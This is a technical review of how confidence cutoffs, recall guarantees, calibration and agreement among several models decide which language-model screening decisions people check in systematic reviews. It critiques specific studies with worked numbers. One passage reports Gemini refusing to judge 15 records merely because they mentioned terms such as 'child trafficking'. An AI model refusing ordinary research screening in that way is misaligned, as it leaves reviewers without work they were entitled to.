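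*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a guarantee for teams that choose from a fixed list of *m* cutoffs when the error rate doesn't move in one direction as the cutoff rises. Under this guarantee, the error can exceed the target by an amount of the order of √(log *m* / *n*), where *n* is the number of labelled items. With 100 cutoffs and 1,000 labelled items, that excess is about 0.07, which is larger than a 5% target. The fixed-order testing that Kotte uses avoids this problem because it doesn't need the error rate to move in one direction.

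### When the new records differ from the labelled ones

Both guarantees require the labelled records to represent the ones the team will screen. Conformal methods need exchangeability, which means shuffling the labelled and new records together would not change the probability of any result. A team can meet this condition by labelling a random sample from the review's own search. Using studies it knew about before searching would violate the condition, since well-known studies are probably easier to recognise.

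Exchangeability also fails when the team adds a database to its search, moves to a new topic, rewrites the prompt or switches models. *Testing the utility of GPT for title and abstract screening* compared three versions of GPT on the same 11,984 records. As the cutoff rose, the first wrong exclusion appeared at 0.4 with the oldest version and at 0.7 with the two later ones. A cutoff of 0.6 would therefore have wrongly excluded at least one study with the oldest version and none with the later two.

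A change in the mix of records can raise the miss rate. Suppose a cutoff misses 2% of recent relevant studies and 17% of older ones. If 20% of the relevant studies in the labelled sample are old, the overall miss rate is 5%. If half of the relevant studies in the new search are old, it rises to 9.5%, even though the miss rate within each group is unchanged. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, correct for this by training a classifier to estimate which group each new item belongs to, then giving more weight to labelled examples from that group. A review team could do something similar with publication dates, but it would need enough older relevant studies in its labelled sample, and the method cannot help with a kind of study that the sample lacks.

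Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that, under unknown changes, the chance of a miss rises by at most the sum of the distances between each labelled record's distribution and the new record's. With 40 labelled records and a distance of 0.01 for each, the limit on that chance rises from 5% to 45%. This is a worst case, but it means the theory guarantees little once conditions change. In Kotte's tests, a cutoff set on one dataset failed to meet the target on another in 14 of 16 cases where the new dataset's overall error rate was above the target.

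### Two cutoffs with people in between

The team can also accept the model's clearest inclusions without a check. This requires two cutoffs, and people read only the records between them. The lower cutoff controls how many relevant studies the review misses, and the upper one controls how many irrelevant papers reach full-text screening.

The cost rule gives both the lower and the upper cutoff. Suppose it assigns a cost of 1 to a check, 100 to losing a relevant study, and 10 to retrieving and reading an irrelevant full paper. Checking a record is better than excluding it when its relevance probability is above 0.01. Checking is better than keeping the record unchecked when (1 − relevance probability) × 10 is more than 1, so when the probability is below 0.90. People therefore check the records with probabilities between 0.01 and 0.90. A team that prefers a recall target can set the lower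 cutoff with one of the sampling methods and the upper one by how many irrelevant full papers it is willing to read.

Some teams vary how thoroughly people check each output instead of choosing between a full check and none. In *Approaches in analyzing predictors of trial failure*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted abstracts into five levels of relevance. A person read only the titles at levels 2 and 3 and the full abstracts at levels 4 and 5. This saves time, but the reader can miss a relevant study at level 2 if its title is uninformative.

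### Budgets, ROC curves and visible bends

With a fixed budget, the team decides how many excluded records people can read and gives them the ones with the highest relevance probabilities. The workload is predictable, and the method needs neither labels nor calibration. But the recall depends on the budget, and the team will not know it without a labelled sample.

Another common choice is the optimal point on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the share of irrelevant records kept at each cutoff. A standard version, Youden's index, selects the cutoff with the largest sum of recall and specificity. This implicitly weights misses against unnecessary inclusions, and the weighting depends on the share of relevant records. With 20 relevant and 980 irrelevant records, one miss lowers recall by 5 percentage points, while one unnecessary inclusion lowers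 specificity by about 0.1. The index therefore treats a miss as 49 times as bad as an unnecessary inclusion. In a review where 27% of the records are relevant, the ratio is only 2.7, although losing a study does no less harm there.

The ROC-optimal cutoff also varies a lot. In *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, the best cutoffs for three small models on three reviews were ratings from 35 to 97. For Llama 3.1 8B alone, the best cutoff was 55 for one review and 97 for another. Sensitivity at these cutoffs was above 80% but never reached 95%, so a ROC-optimal cutoff can miss a team's recall standard.

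Under the bend rule, the team reads records in order of score and plots the number of relevant records found against the number read. The curve usually climbs steeply and then flattens, and the team stops at the bend. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) compared this rule with a method that estimates the total number of relevant records from a statistical model and stops once the estimate is stable. The model-based method came closest to its recall targets overall, but for high targets it took about as much reviewing effort as the bend rule.

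Neither method guarantees a particular level of recall. A bend shows that relevant records have become rarer, but a review may still need the few that remain. Some teams instead look for a bend in the sorted scores, which requires no reading. This is risky with language models because many of their scores are tied near 0 or 1. The bend then marks where the model's decision changes from inclusion to exclusion, so a cutoff there leaves all the wrong exclusions unchecked.

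### Which methods need calibration

Recalibration that keeps the records in the same order doesn't change which ones a recall target selects. If Platt scaling with a positive slope turns a score of 0.15 into 0.02, a cutoff at that score moves with it and the same records stay above it. Cutoffs based on a fixed budget, an ROC optimum or a bend in the curve of records found also select the same records as before. A bend in the curve of scores may fall at a different record, because recalibration changes the shape of that curve.

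Isotonic regression can change which records people check by creating ties, as it did for the records at 0.40 and 0.60 in the earlier example. A team whose cutoff had been 0.60 would now have to read the ten records at 0.40 as well, or choose among the tied records at random.

The cost rule is different because it sets the cutoff from the price ratio rather than from the scores. The cutoff stays at 0.01 whatever scores the model gives, so recalibrating them changes which records are above it.

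Calibration also matters when a team takes a cutoff from one review to another, since a cutoff of 0.01 has to mean the same thing in both. In their Llama 2 tests, Wang and colleagues set each review's uncalibrated cutoff to the median of the cutoffs that had worked for the other reviews, and only about half of the reviews reached the target of 95% recall. This is roughly the expected result, because a median is by definition too high for half of the reviews. A more cautious choice, such as the lowest of the earlier cutoffs, would fail less often but leave people with more to read.

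They also tried lowering the cutoff to the lowest score among the studies the team already knew about before the search. With the smaller Llama 2 model, 77% of 39 reviews reached 95% recall, compared with 51% for the median cutoff, but the work saved fell by almost half. Because known studies are not a random sample, this method offers no guarantee either.

Recall can differ between reviews even when the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose two reviews each exclude 1,500 records below a calibrated cutoff of 0.01, and the excluded records have an average relevance probability of 0.002. Each review would miss three relevant studies on average. If one review has 60 relevant studies and the other has ten, their recall would be about 95% and 70%. A calibrated cutoff keeps the value of checking one more record the same across reviews, but reviewers have to test whether they have met a recall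 target in each review separately.

| If the team | It can use | Relevant records it must label | Calibrated scores needed? | What it can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can put a price on a lost study | The cost rule, with a second cutoff if the model may also keep records unchecked | Enough to check calibration near each cutoff | Yes | Each check is worth its cost, if the prices and probabilities are right |
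| Needs a strong claim about this review | A preset cutoff, or one set by a rank fixed in advance | 59 with no misses, 93 with one, 124 with two | No | 95% confidence that recall is at least 95% |
| Can accept a target met on average | Conformal risk control | At least 19 with no misses, 39 with one | No | At most a 5% chance of missing the next relevant record, averaged over possible samples |
| Has a fixed amount of time | A budget, spent on the highest-scoring exclusions | None | No | A known workload, with unknown recall |
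| Wants to compare models on a labelled review | The ROC optimum | Enough to draw the curve | No | The best sum of recall and specificity on those data |
| Is reading a ranked list and has no recall standard to meet | The bend in the curve of records found | Those found while reading | No | Relevant records have become rarer |
| Wants to reuse a cutoff from another review | The old cutoff, after recalibration and a new test | As many as the claim requires | Yes | Nothing about recall until the new test |

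## What tests of confidence cutoffs have found

Most tests of confidence cutoffs are simulations. Researchers take finished reviews, have a model screen the records again, and work out what a cutoff would have achieved if people had checked the flagged records. The simulated checker repeats the original human decision, so it never makes a mistake. Some tests flag the model's low-confidence decisions, while others keep only the records whose relevance score is above a cutoff.

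### Loon Lens and its four labels

Loon Lens is a screening program in which several AI agents judge each record. It labels its confidence in every decision as low, medium, high or very high, based partly on the agents' own ratings and partly on how many agents took part and of what type. Its developers tested the labels on 3,796 records from eight reviews by Canada's Drug Agency, of which 287 were relevant. Disher, Janoudi and Rada (2024), in *Agentic AI for Streamlining Title and Abstract Screening*, simulated a check of every decision labelled low or medium. Their percentages imply these counts:

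| Label | Relevant, kept | Relevant, excluded | Irrelevant, kept | Irrelevant, excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24 | 1 | 69 | 14 |
| Medium | 19 | 0 | 33 | 34 |
| High | 43 | 2 | 33 | 591 |
| Very high | 198 | 0 | 32 | 2,703 |

Records labeled low or medium confidence make up 5.1% of the total (194 records) but contain 60.6% of the errors (103 of 170). Checking them corrects 102 false inclusions and recovers one missed study. This raises precision from 63% to 81%, but recall only from 99.0% to 99.3%.

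The other two missed studies were labelled "high", so this check would not find them. To recover them, people would have to read all 593 exclusions with that label. The labels did give some information about missed studies, because none of the 2,703 exclusions labelled "very high" was wrong. A team that checked every exclusion below "very high" and no inclusions would have read 642 records and recovered all three studies. But this rule was chosen with the results already known, and three missed studies are too few to show that it would work again.

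Of the 194 checks, 145 would have been on inclusions, which someone reads at the full-text stage anyway. Checking them early still saves the team from obtaining and reading 102 irrelevant papers, some of which would cost money. The later journal version, *Validating Loon Lens 1.0 for Autonomous Abstract Screening* (Janoudi, Uzun and colleagues), simulates checking only inclusions. Precision is again 81% when people check the 145 low- and medium-confidence inclusions, and rises to 90% when they also check the 76 high-confidence ones. Recall stays at 99.0% in both cases, because checking inclusions cannot recover an excluded study.

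Loon Lens missed so few relevant studies in these reviews that a confidence check could barely improve recall. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the same kind of check would work with a model that misses 10% or 20% of relevant studies.

### Why the labels looked well calibrated

Disher and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the chance of an error from the label, and reported excellent calibration. This result was almost inevitable, because the regression has four coefficients for four labels and so reproduces the observed error rate of each label. For example, Loon Lens was wrong on 70 of the 108 records labelled "low", and the regression predicts an error rate of 0.65. Even labels assigned at random would have passed this test, although the predicted error rates would then have been nearly the same for every label.

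The researchers also drew 1,000 bootstrap samples, each by picking records at random, with replacement, from the original 3,796. This shows how much the error rates might vary if the same eight reviews had returned slightly different records. It does not show what would happen in a ninth review with vaguer abstracts or a harder question, because every sample comes from the same eight reviews. A better test would be to fit the regression on seven reviews, measure its calibration on the eighth, and repeat until each review had been left out once.

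Loon Lens's confidence label alone predicted errors with an AUC of 0.86. In the journal version, Janoudi and colleagues added the decision itself, include or exclude, and the AUC rose to 0.98. The AUC is that high mostly because Loon Lens's inclusions were wrong much more often than its exclusions. Of the 170 errors, 167 were false inclusions, so the decision alone would give an AUC of about 0.95.

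### The same cutoff can mean very different workloads

*Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review* (2025) compares confidence cutoffs of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on ten Cochrane reviews. For each cutoff it reports a ratio, presumably the share of records below the cutoff. At 0.9, the ratio ranges from 5% to 32% across the reviews, so a team could not have predicted its workload from the cutoff alone.

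Raising the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the average share of records given a second look from 5.5% to 15%, but raised the F1 score by only about 0.01. In one review, F1 fell. The second look therefore seems to have corrected few errors in the extra records. F1 weights precision and recall equally, so even this small gain may not have come from recovering missed studies.

Letting the model label records as uncertain does not always help either. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) describes a benchmark by Behrouzian and colleagues with 1,000 abstracts from Cochrane reviews. GPT-5.1 and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo both performed better when they excluded papers outright than when they could call them unsure. GPT-5.1's recall ranged from 32% to 72% across set-ups. The label's value depends on how reviewers handle the records that get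 it. In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, a review of treatments for brittle bone disease, the team kept every record that GPT-4o marked "maybe". The model wrongly kept 96 studies in the first round but found all 13 that people chose for the final review.

### Cutoffs on relevance ratings

An early test of relevance ratings shows that results can change sharply from one cutoff to the next. In May 2023, Issaiy, Ghanaati and colleagues had ChatGPT rate 1,198 radiology records, 148 of them relevant, for *Methodological insights into ChatGPT's screening performance in systematic reviews* (2024).

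| Lowest rating kept | Share of records kept | Relevant records lost | Recall | Irrelevant records kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 7 | 95% | 486 |
| 3 | 42% | 8 | 95% | 366 |
| 4 | 20% | 41 | 72% | 138 |
| 5 | 2% | 133 | 10% | 13 |

Raising the cutoff from 2 to 3 saved people from reading 120 irrelevant records and lost one relevant record. Raising it from 3 to 4 lost another 33 relevant records. A team that wanted 85% recall could not set a cutoff for it, because the scale has no step between 3 and 4. ChatGPT still compared well with three people who screened the same records. The people found 55% to 74% of the relevant records, although they kept far fewer irrelevant ones (13 to 68).

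A model may not use the extra steps on a scale from 0 to 100. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* tested three small models on three finished reviews with 30,566 records in total, using cutoffs of 25, 50 and 75 fixed in advance. In the largest review, Llama 3.1 8B found 99.7% of the relevant records and correctly excluded only about 13% of the irrelevant ones at all three cutoffs, so almost none of its ratings can have been between 25 and 75. GPT-4o mini found only 74.5% of the relevant records in the same review at a cutoff of 50.

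The researchers chose the best cutoffs in a later analysis of the same records, taking the point on each ROC curve closest to perfect recall and specificity. The results at those cutoffs are therefore somewhat optimistic. The best cutoffs also ranged from 35 to 97 across models and reviews, so a team starting a new review would not know which cutoff to use.

The preset cutoffs did much better when the researchers counted only studies that had passed full-text screening. At a cutoff of 75, a majority vote of the three models kept all 80 of these studies and excluded between 86% and 96% of the other records. Many of the records that the models had missed under the first reference standard were therefore ones that people later excluded. The 80 studies come from only three reviews, but this is a good result for small models from 2024.

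A team can also set the cutoff from each review's own ratings. Luo, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *Ordinal Response Elicitation for Systematic Review Screening with GPT*, found that keeping records rated seven or higher gave a sensitivity and specificity of about 80%. Using the mean rating as the cutoff raised sensitivity to nearly 100%. This probably works because most records are irrelevant and get low ratings, which pull the mean down. But a broader search that returned more plainly irrelevant records would lower the cutoff further, giving people more borderline records to read even if it found no more relevant studies.

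### Cutoffs set for a recall target

In their 2024 tests of Llama 2, Wang and colleagues set each review's cutoff using the other reviews in the collection, and only about half of the reviews reached 95% recall. To add a simple safety margin, they repeated the tests with cutoffs that had kept every relevant record in the other reviews. In a collection of 50 reviews of diagnostic tests, the share that reached 95% recall with the smaller model rose from 52% to 96%. However, the share of records the model could exclude fell from 44% to 20%.

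The margin worked less well in two other collections of reviews. With the same model and rule, only 65% of reviews in a collection on treatments reached 95% recall, and 56% did in a third collection. A team could not have known from the first collection that the margin would be too small for the others.

Roche's workflow sets the cutoff within the review itself. For *Calibrating Large Language Model Probabilities to Achieve Target Recall*, three Roche employees took GPT-4o's token probabilities for "include" and "exclude" from one finished screening dataset and recalibrated them with isotonic regression. Using the 20/20/60 split described earlier, they tested the cutoff on records that weren't used to choose it, which avoids the optimism of the small-model cutoffs. The process reached 83% recall and 56% precision on the test records.

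It is hard to judge whether the workflow succeeded, because the published abstract gives neither the recall target nor the number of records. If the target was 95%, the workflow fell well short. It lost 17% of the relevant records, which is also worse than the 13% that a single human screener misses. The two reported percentages imply that the model kept only about 1.5 records for each relevant one in the test set, which is very selective for abstract screening. A lower cutoff would probably have recovered some of the lost studies while adding a modest amount of reading. The abstract describes the cutoff as a "control knob" but reports the result for only one setting.

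### A cutoff at the bend

*Towards LLM Accelerated Rapid Reviews for Software Tool Discovery* (Nyyssölä, Mazhar and colleagues, June 2026) describes a rapid review of tools that detect faults in software logs. Two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, each gave all 3,233 records a probability of inclusion, and the team averaged the two. They set the cutoff at 0.90, where the curve of sorted averages began to drop steeply. This kept 569 records, or 18%. Of the other 2,664, people screened only those in a validation sample.

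For that sample, two people judged each of 386 abstracts, half from the kept records and half from the excluded ones, and a third settled disagreements. The team reports a precision of 93% and a recall of 91%. The precision is sound, but the recall is too high for the review as a whole, because excluded records make up only half the sample and a much larger share of the review. The reported figures imply that 180 of the 193 sampled inclusions and 18 of the 193 sampled exclusions were relevant, so recall within the sample is 180 out of 198. But if 9.3% of all 2,664 exclusions were relevant, the model missed about 248 relevant papers and kept about 531, for a recall of about 68%. Because the sample contains only 18 misses, the true figure could be anywhere from about 58% to 77%.

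The team could have used its scores to find many of the relevant papers it missed. About 400 records had an average probability between 0.25 and 0.90. If the probabilities were roughly calibrated, about half of those records would be relevant, which would account for most of the estimated misses. Reading 400 abstracts would have added some hours to the roughly four hours of human work. The team wanted a quick list of working tools and may reasonably have preferred speed, but a review meant to cover all the evidence could not accept missing these papers.

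### Do published reviews use the confidence they collect?

Some teams use a model's confidence to decide which records people check, but seldom in a way that protects recall, and they often don't report how many records were flagged. The best-documented example is *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (Li, Varquez and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the heat that buildings, traffic and industry release. Claude Opus 4.7 screened 3,035 records and labelled its confidence in each decision as high, medium or low. Two people independently checked the medium- and low-confidence inclusions and the low-confidence exclusions.

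The rule sent 262 records (8.6%) to a person, 237 that the model had included and 25 that it had excluded. Few exclusions were checked because the model labelled only 1% of them "low", and a "medium" label sent inclusions to a person but not exclusions. To protect recall, the rule should have been stricter on exclusions, because recall falls when relevant records are wrongly excluded.

The team then went back to the 2,497 exclusions that the rule had not flagged. Rerunning the model on them led to 25 more relevant papers, and then reviewing the medium-confidence exclusions added 12. The first round of screening had produced 496 papers, so the confidence rule had missed about 7% of the relevant papers that the team eventually found through screening. Flagging medium-confidence exclusions from the start would have caught at least the last 12.

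For a September 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, Wang, Qasem and colleagues had two Llama models screen 1,888 records and state their confidence from 0% to 100%. People reviewed any record with a confidence below 80% and any on which the models disagreed. The methods section does not give how many records fell below 80%. The number may have been small, since Xiong and colleagues found that models mostly state confidences between 80% and 100%.

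The team also compared the models with human decisions on 150 records. Working alone, before any human check, one model found 80% of the relevant records and the other found 67.5%. The comparison does not show whether the models' confidence was below 80% on the records they missed, so other teams cannot use it to decide whether to copy the cutoff.

The paper describes its sample as random, but 53% of the sampled records were relevant, while only 21% of all 1,888 records went on to full-text review. If half of all the records were relevant, the process lost most of the relevant ones. The team more likely chose the sample to contain similar numbers of relevant and irrelevant records.

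Other teams instead vary how much people read according to each record's relevance. *Approaches in analyzing predictors of trial failure*, in which a person read only the titles of records of middling relevance, reports 100% sensitivity and about 84% specificity for each of its two screening steps. Some teams use no confidence score. For *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of software testing, Claude Opus 4.8 decided whether to keep each of the 2,245 records. Two people then screened all 178 that it kept and a random tenth of those it excluded.

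### The case for letting the model decide every record

At the ISPOR Europe conference in November 2026, Malik and Goodlad argued in *EVERY RECORD OR RANK AND STOP?* that a language model should decide on every record rather than rank them. When people stop partway down a ranked list, they miss any relevant studies in the unread part without knowing it. Malik and Goodlad say that a model that gives a decision and a reason for each record leaves no unread part, and that falling prices have made this affordable.

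Malik and a co-author tested Claude Opus 4.8 on two public datasets. The model compared each title and abstract with the review's criteria for patients, treatments, comparisons and outcomes, following rules that favoured inclusion. The first dataset contained 1,268 records from four Cochrane reviews, and the model kept all 100 abstracts that people had kept and all 49 studies in the final reviews. In the second, which covered 38 topics, it kept 191 of 202 relevant records, or 94.6%. Both authors work at Cogience, a London firm where Malik is managing partner, so they presumably have a commercial interest in the method.

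The smaller test kept all 100 relevant abstracts, which is enough to be 95% confident that recall is at least 97% on records like those in its four reviews. But the larger test suggests that recall is lower on other reviews. It missed 11 of 202 relevant records, which gives a 95% interval for recall of about 90% to 97%. The average topic had about five relevant records, so a single miss in such a topic would lower its recall to 80%. The 11 misses could have left as many as 11 of the 38 topics with recall below 95%.

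Malik and Goodlad do not report in their abstract how many irrelevant records the model kept in either dataset. They say that every disagreement in the first dataset was an unnecessary inclusion, but that would also be true of a model that kept all 1,268 records. Without precision or a count of kept records, a team cannot tell how much reading the method saves. Malik and Goodlad also compare the model's recall with published results for ranking tools instead of running such a tool on the same records. Because Cochrane publishes the list of studies in each review, some of the answers may have been in the model's training data.

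If the model excludes a relevant study and nobody reads the record, the study is missed without anyone noticing, just as it would be at the unread bottom of a ranked list. This weakens the argument about the unread part of the list. The 11 misses are known only because people had already labelled those records. The method does give a reason for each exclusion, which gives a checker something to look for.

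*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares nine sets of screening decisions, some from people and some from language models, on a topic with less clear-cut criteria. Seven of the 316 confirmed eligible records appeared in only one set, each time in a set produced by a human process. The study advises against letting an untested model exclude records by itself, and suggests using models to prioritize records or flag uncertain cases for people.

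Even when a model decides on every record, people can still check some of its decisions. According to Malik and Goodlad, the few records missed in the larger dataset had abstracts that lacked the deciding term. A model could flag such an exclusion for missing information, even if it gives the decision high confidence. Malik and Goodlad logged a reason for every decision, so they could count how many of the 11 missed records this rule would have sent to a person, and how many correct exclusions it would also have sent.

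## Sending records to a person when models disagree

A team can use disagreement between models, instead of confidence scores, to choose which records people check. Several models judge each record separately, the team accepts the decisions on which all the models agree, and people decide the rest. The method copies the usual arrangement of two human screeners, and it works with any model that returns a decision.

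Suppose three models screen the 2,000 records from the first example, of which 60 are relevant, and vote as follows.

| Models that include the record | Relevant | Not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 60 |
| 2 | 6 | 60 |
| 1 | 3 | 160 |
| 0 | 3 | 1,660 |

The team can turn these votes into decisions in several ways. The last row of the next table assumes that people make no mistakes.

| Rule | Relevant records lost | Irrelevant records kept | Abstracts people read |
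|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a record only if all three models include it | 12 | 60 | 0 |
| Keep it if at least two include it (majority vote) | 6 | 120 | 0 |
| Keep it if any model includes it | 3 | 280 | 0 |
| Accept unanimous decisions and have people settle the rest | 3 | 60 | 229 |

The last two rules lose the same three studies, because both lose a relevant record only when every model excludes it. Recall under either rule therefore depends on how often that happens. The rules differ in how much people read at each stage. If one model's vote is enough to keep a record, 337 papers go to full-text screening. If the models must be unanimous, people read 229 abstracts and send 117 papers on to full text.

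### Unanimous decisions in six datasets

Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, tested unanimity on six datasets. Two came from their own review, for which they used GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, from three different companies. For the other four, they reanalysed published decisions by other models. In three of those four, the decisions came from two OpenAI models and one Llama model, so these datasets don't test agreement across three separate model families.

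| Dataset | Records | Unanimous | Recall of majority vote, all records | Recall, unanimous records only | Alpha | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bannach-Brown | 200 | 79% | 96% | 97% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Meijboom | 132 | 57% | 100% | 100% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Menon | 173 | 61% | 81% | 85% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Measles | 1,998 | 82% | 84% | 88% | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Own review, labelled sample | 471 | 85% | 92% | 98% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
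| Own review, all records | 2,499 | 82% | 93% | 99% | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The two recall columns cover different records, so they are not a fair test of Hilkenmeier and colleagues' conclusion that unanimity performs better than a majority vote. When all three models agree, the majority vote gives the same decision, so unanimity's higher recall comes entirely from leaving out the harder records. A fairer comparison would use recall after people have settled the disagreements. The reported percentages for the labelled sample imply that it held about 65 to 70 relevant records and that the majority vote lost five or six of them. Unanimity lost one. If people settled the 69 disagreements correctly, recall would rise from 92% to between 98% and 99%, a real gain for a small amount of reading.

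The models agreed on 50 relevant records and missed one of them, a miss rate of 2% (exact 95% confidence interval 0.05% to 10.6%). This estimate is probably too low, because the researchers revised their prompt 22 times using these same 471 records.

The 1,647 unanimous records outside the sample are better evidence because they played no part in writing the prompt. One reviewer screened all of them as an extra check. The published counts imply that the models wrongly excluded one of 187 relevant records, with an upper limit of 2.9% on the rate of such errors. But a person screening alone also misses relevant studies, and any study that both the reviewer and the models missed would not be counted.

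### The test before using the method

Hilkenmeier and colleagues advise teams to try the method on a labelled sample first and to go ahead only if the unanimous decisions reach an F1 score of 0.9 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.8. Alpha measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. With *N* records in total, the formula for include-or-exclude decisions is:

alpha = 1 − *N* × (FP + FN) / [(TP + FP)(TN + FP) + (TP + FN)(TN + FN)]

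In their labelled sample, the models agreed correctly on 49 inclusions and 348 exclusions, and agreed wrongly on 4 inclusions and 1 exclusion. Alpha is therefore 1 − 402 × 5 / 36,106, or 0.94.

Testing first is sensible, but these two measures are a poor choice for protecting recall because both count a lost study the same as an unnecessary inclusion. Of the six datasets, only Meijboom fails the test, although the models lost no relevant records there. Menon passes, although they lost 15% of the relevant records on which they agreed, and so does the measles dataset, where they lost 12%. The measles models came from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and the reported percentages imply that all three wrongly excluded roughly 60 of the same records. A team that uses this test should add a minimum recall and sample enough relevant records to check it.

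### How much reading unanimity saves

The search for the case study found 2,514 records. Three people screened the 471 in the labelled sample, and the models agreed on 1,647 of the others. That left 396, including 15 that Gemini refused to judge because they contained terms such as "child trafficking". One reviewer screened the 396 and disagreed with the models' majority vote on 120, which then went to an expert. The high rate of disagreement suggests these records were hard to judge.

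Hilkenmeier and colleagues report a saving of over 70%, comparing 1,458 human decisions with the 5,028 needed for two people to screen everything. Their total counts two reviewers for the labelled sample, but they describe three. With three, the total is 1,929 and the saving is 62%. If two people had screened each of the 396 remaining records, as the proposed workflow does by default, the saving would have been about 56%, before counting any time spent resolving disagreements. The models cost about $100 to run on the unlabelled records, so people's time matters far more than the price of a third model.

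### Errors that models share

If three models each miss 5% of the relevant records and their errors are independent, all three miss 0.0125% of them (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05), so even a very large review would probably lose none. But if 3% of the relevant abstracts lack the term that decides eligibility, and each model excludes any record without it, all three miss that 3%, which is 240 times as much as independence predicts. Because the models agree, these records are not flagged for a person to check, and adding more models of the same kind would not help.

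Real screening models fall between these two cases. Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, had several models screen 119,695 records from 23 Cochrane reviews. Only 271 of the records were relevant. They report recall for each model and each pair, so we can calculate how many relevant records both models in a pair missed.

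| Pair | First model missed | Second model missed | Both missed | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 48 | 17 | 5 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26 | 66 | 18 | 6 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B | 26 | 43 | 13 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66 | 48 | 30 | 12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B | 66 | 43 | 23 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43 | 48 | 23 | 8 |

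Every pair of models shared two to four times as many misses as would be expected if their errors were independent, even though the two models came from different companies. Of the 26 relevant records that GPT-4o missed, Claude also missed 17. One plausible cause is that some abstracts didn't show that the study was eligible, since the reference standard was the list of studies in each finished review. Another is that all the models worked from the same written criteria, and a vague criterion can lead them all to the same mistake.

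Disagreement was still a useful signal. GPT-4o and Claude disagreed on about 4,900 records (4% of the total), 40 of which were relevant. If people had read them all and made no mistakes, recall would have been 94%, compared with 90% for GPT-4o alone and 82% for Claude alone. That is a good improvement for the amount of reading, but it falls short of 95% because both models missed the same 17 relevant records.

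Research outside screening suggests that using better models may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions and on rating résumés, and found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Choosing models from different companies did not guarantee independent errors either. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly known link between them, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

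An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 were wrong on 160 questions, each with ten possible answers. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100%. The answer key may be wrong for some of the 160 questions, and errors in a review's reference standard could likewise make screening models appear to share mistakes.

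These multiple-choice figures don't translate directly into a number of lost studies. When two models are both wrong about a yes-or-no decision, they have given the same answer, so the important figure for screening is how often they are wrong about the same record. A team can measure this in its own labelled sample by counting the relevant records that all its models excluded and comparing that count with the number expected if the models' errors were independent.

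### Choosing the number of votes

Sanghera and colleagues tested two rules for combining the decisions of two models, keeping a record if either model included it or only if both did. Across the full set of records, four pairs reached 100% recall, all under the first rule. Each of these pairs contained GPT-3.5 with a prompt that strongly favoured inclusion. GPT-3.5 alone had found every relevant record by keeping about 58% of all records, so the second model could only add irrelevant ones.

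Among the other pairs, GPT-4o with Llama had the highest recall, 95%, and correctly excluded 76% of all records. GPT-4o with Claude had a recall of 94% and excluded 94%. Requiring both models to include a record left less to read but missed many more studies. Under that rule, Gemini with Claude excluded 99% of the records and had a recall of 69%.

With more models, a team can also choose how many votes a record needs. Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, tested this on a review of software for automating reviews, using 22 open-weight models. They scored each rule by F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall:

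F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

In a pool of the five best set-ups, requiring three votes gave the highest F2, 0.81. In a pool of ten set-ups chosen for high recall, the best rule required nine votes and scored 0.80. The best single set-ups in the two pools scored 0.79 and 0.75, so voting helped slightly. A simple majority was the best rule only in the first pool, and a team needs labelled records to find the best number of votes.

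For their actual screening, Zabaleta and Lin wanted higher recall, so they kept a record if it received at least three votes in the first pool or four in the second. On their labelled test records, this rule found every relevant record with a precision of 27.5%. However, at most 52 of those records were relevant, and they chose the rule because it did well on them. They then applied it to 40,981 other records and read the 4,165 it kept. They also checked 500 of the 36,816 it excluded and found two relevant ones. At that rate, the rule would have missed about 147 relevant studies, compared with the 1,819 they found. That puts recall at about 93%, but with only two misses in the sample, it could be anywhere from 77% to 99%.

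*SciLitBench* also compares voting with "routing" at the full-text stage. In this method, the length of a paper determines how many models' outputs count towards the decision, and the weight given to each one is learned. Routing here doesn't mean sending papers to people. Across 300 randomly chosen pools of models, routing had an average F2 of 0.97, compared with 0.93 for majority voting and 0.88 for the best single model.

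These scores are weak evidence that routing can screen full texts, because 172 of the 200 labelled papers were relevant. Including every paper would give a precision of 0.86, a recall of 1 and an F2 of 0.97, the same as routing. Voting seems to have done worse by this measure than no screening at all. In the main test, no combination beat Llama 3.3 70B alone, which found every relevant paper with a precision of 0.91.

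### Unanimity among runs of one model

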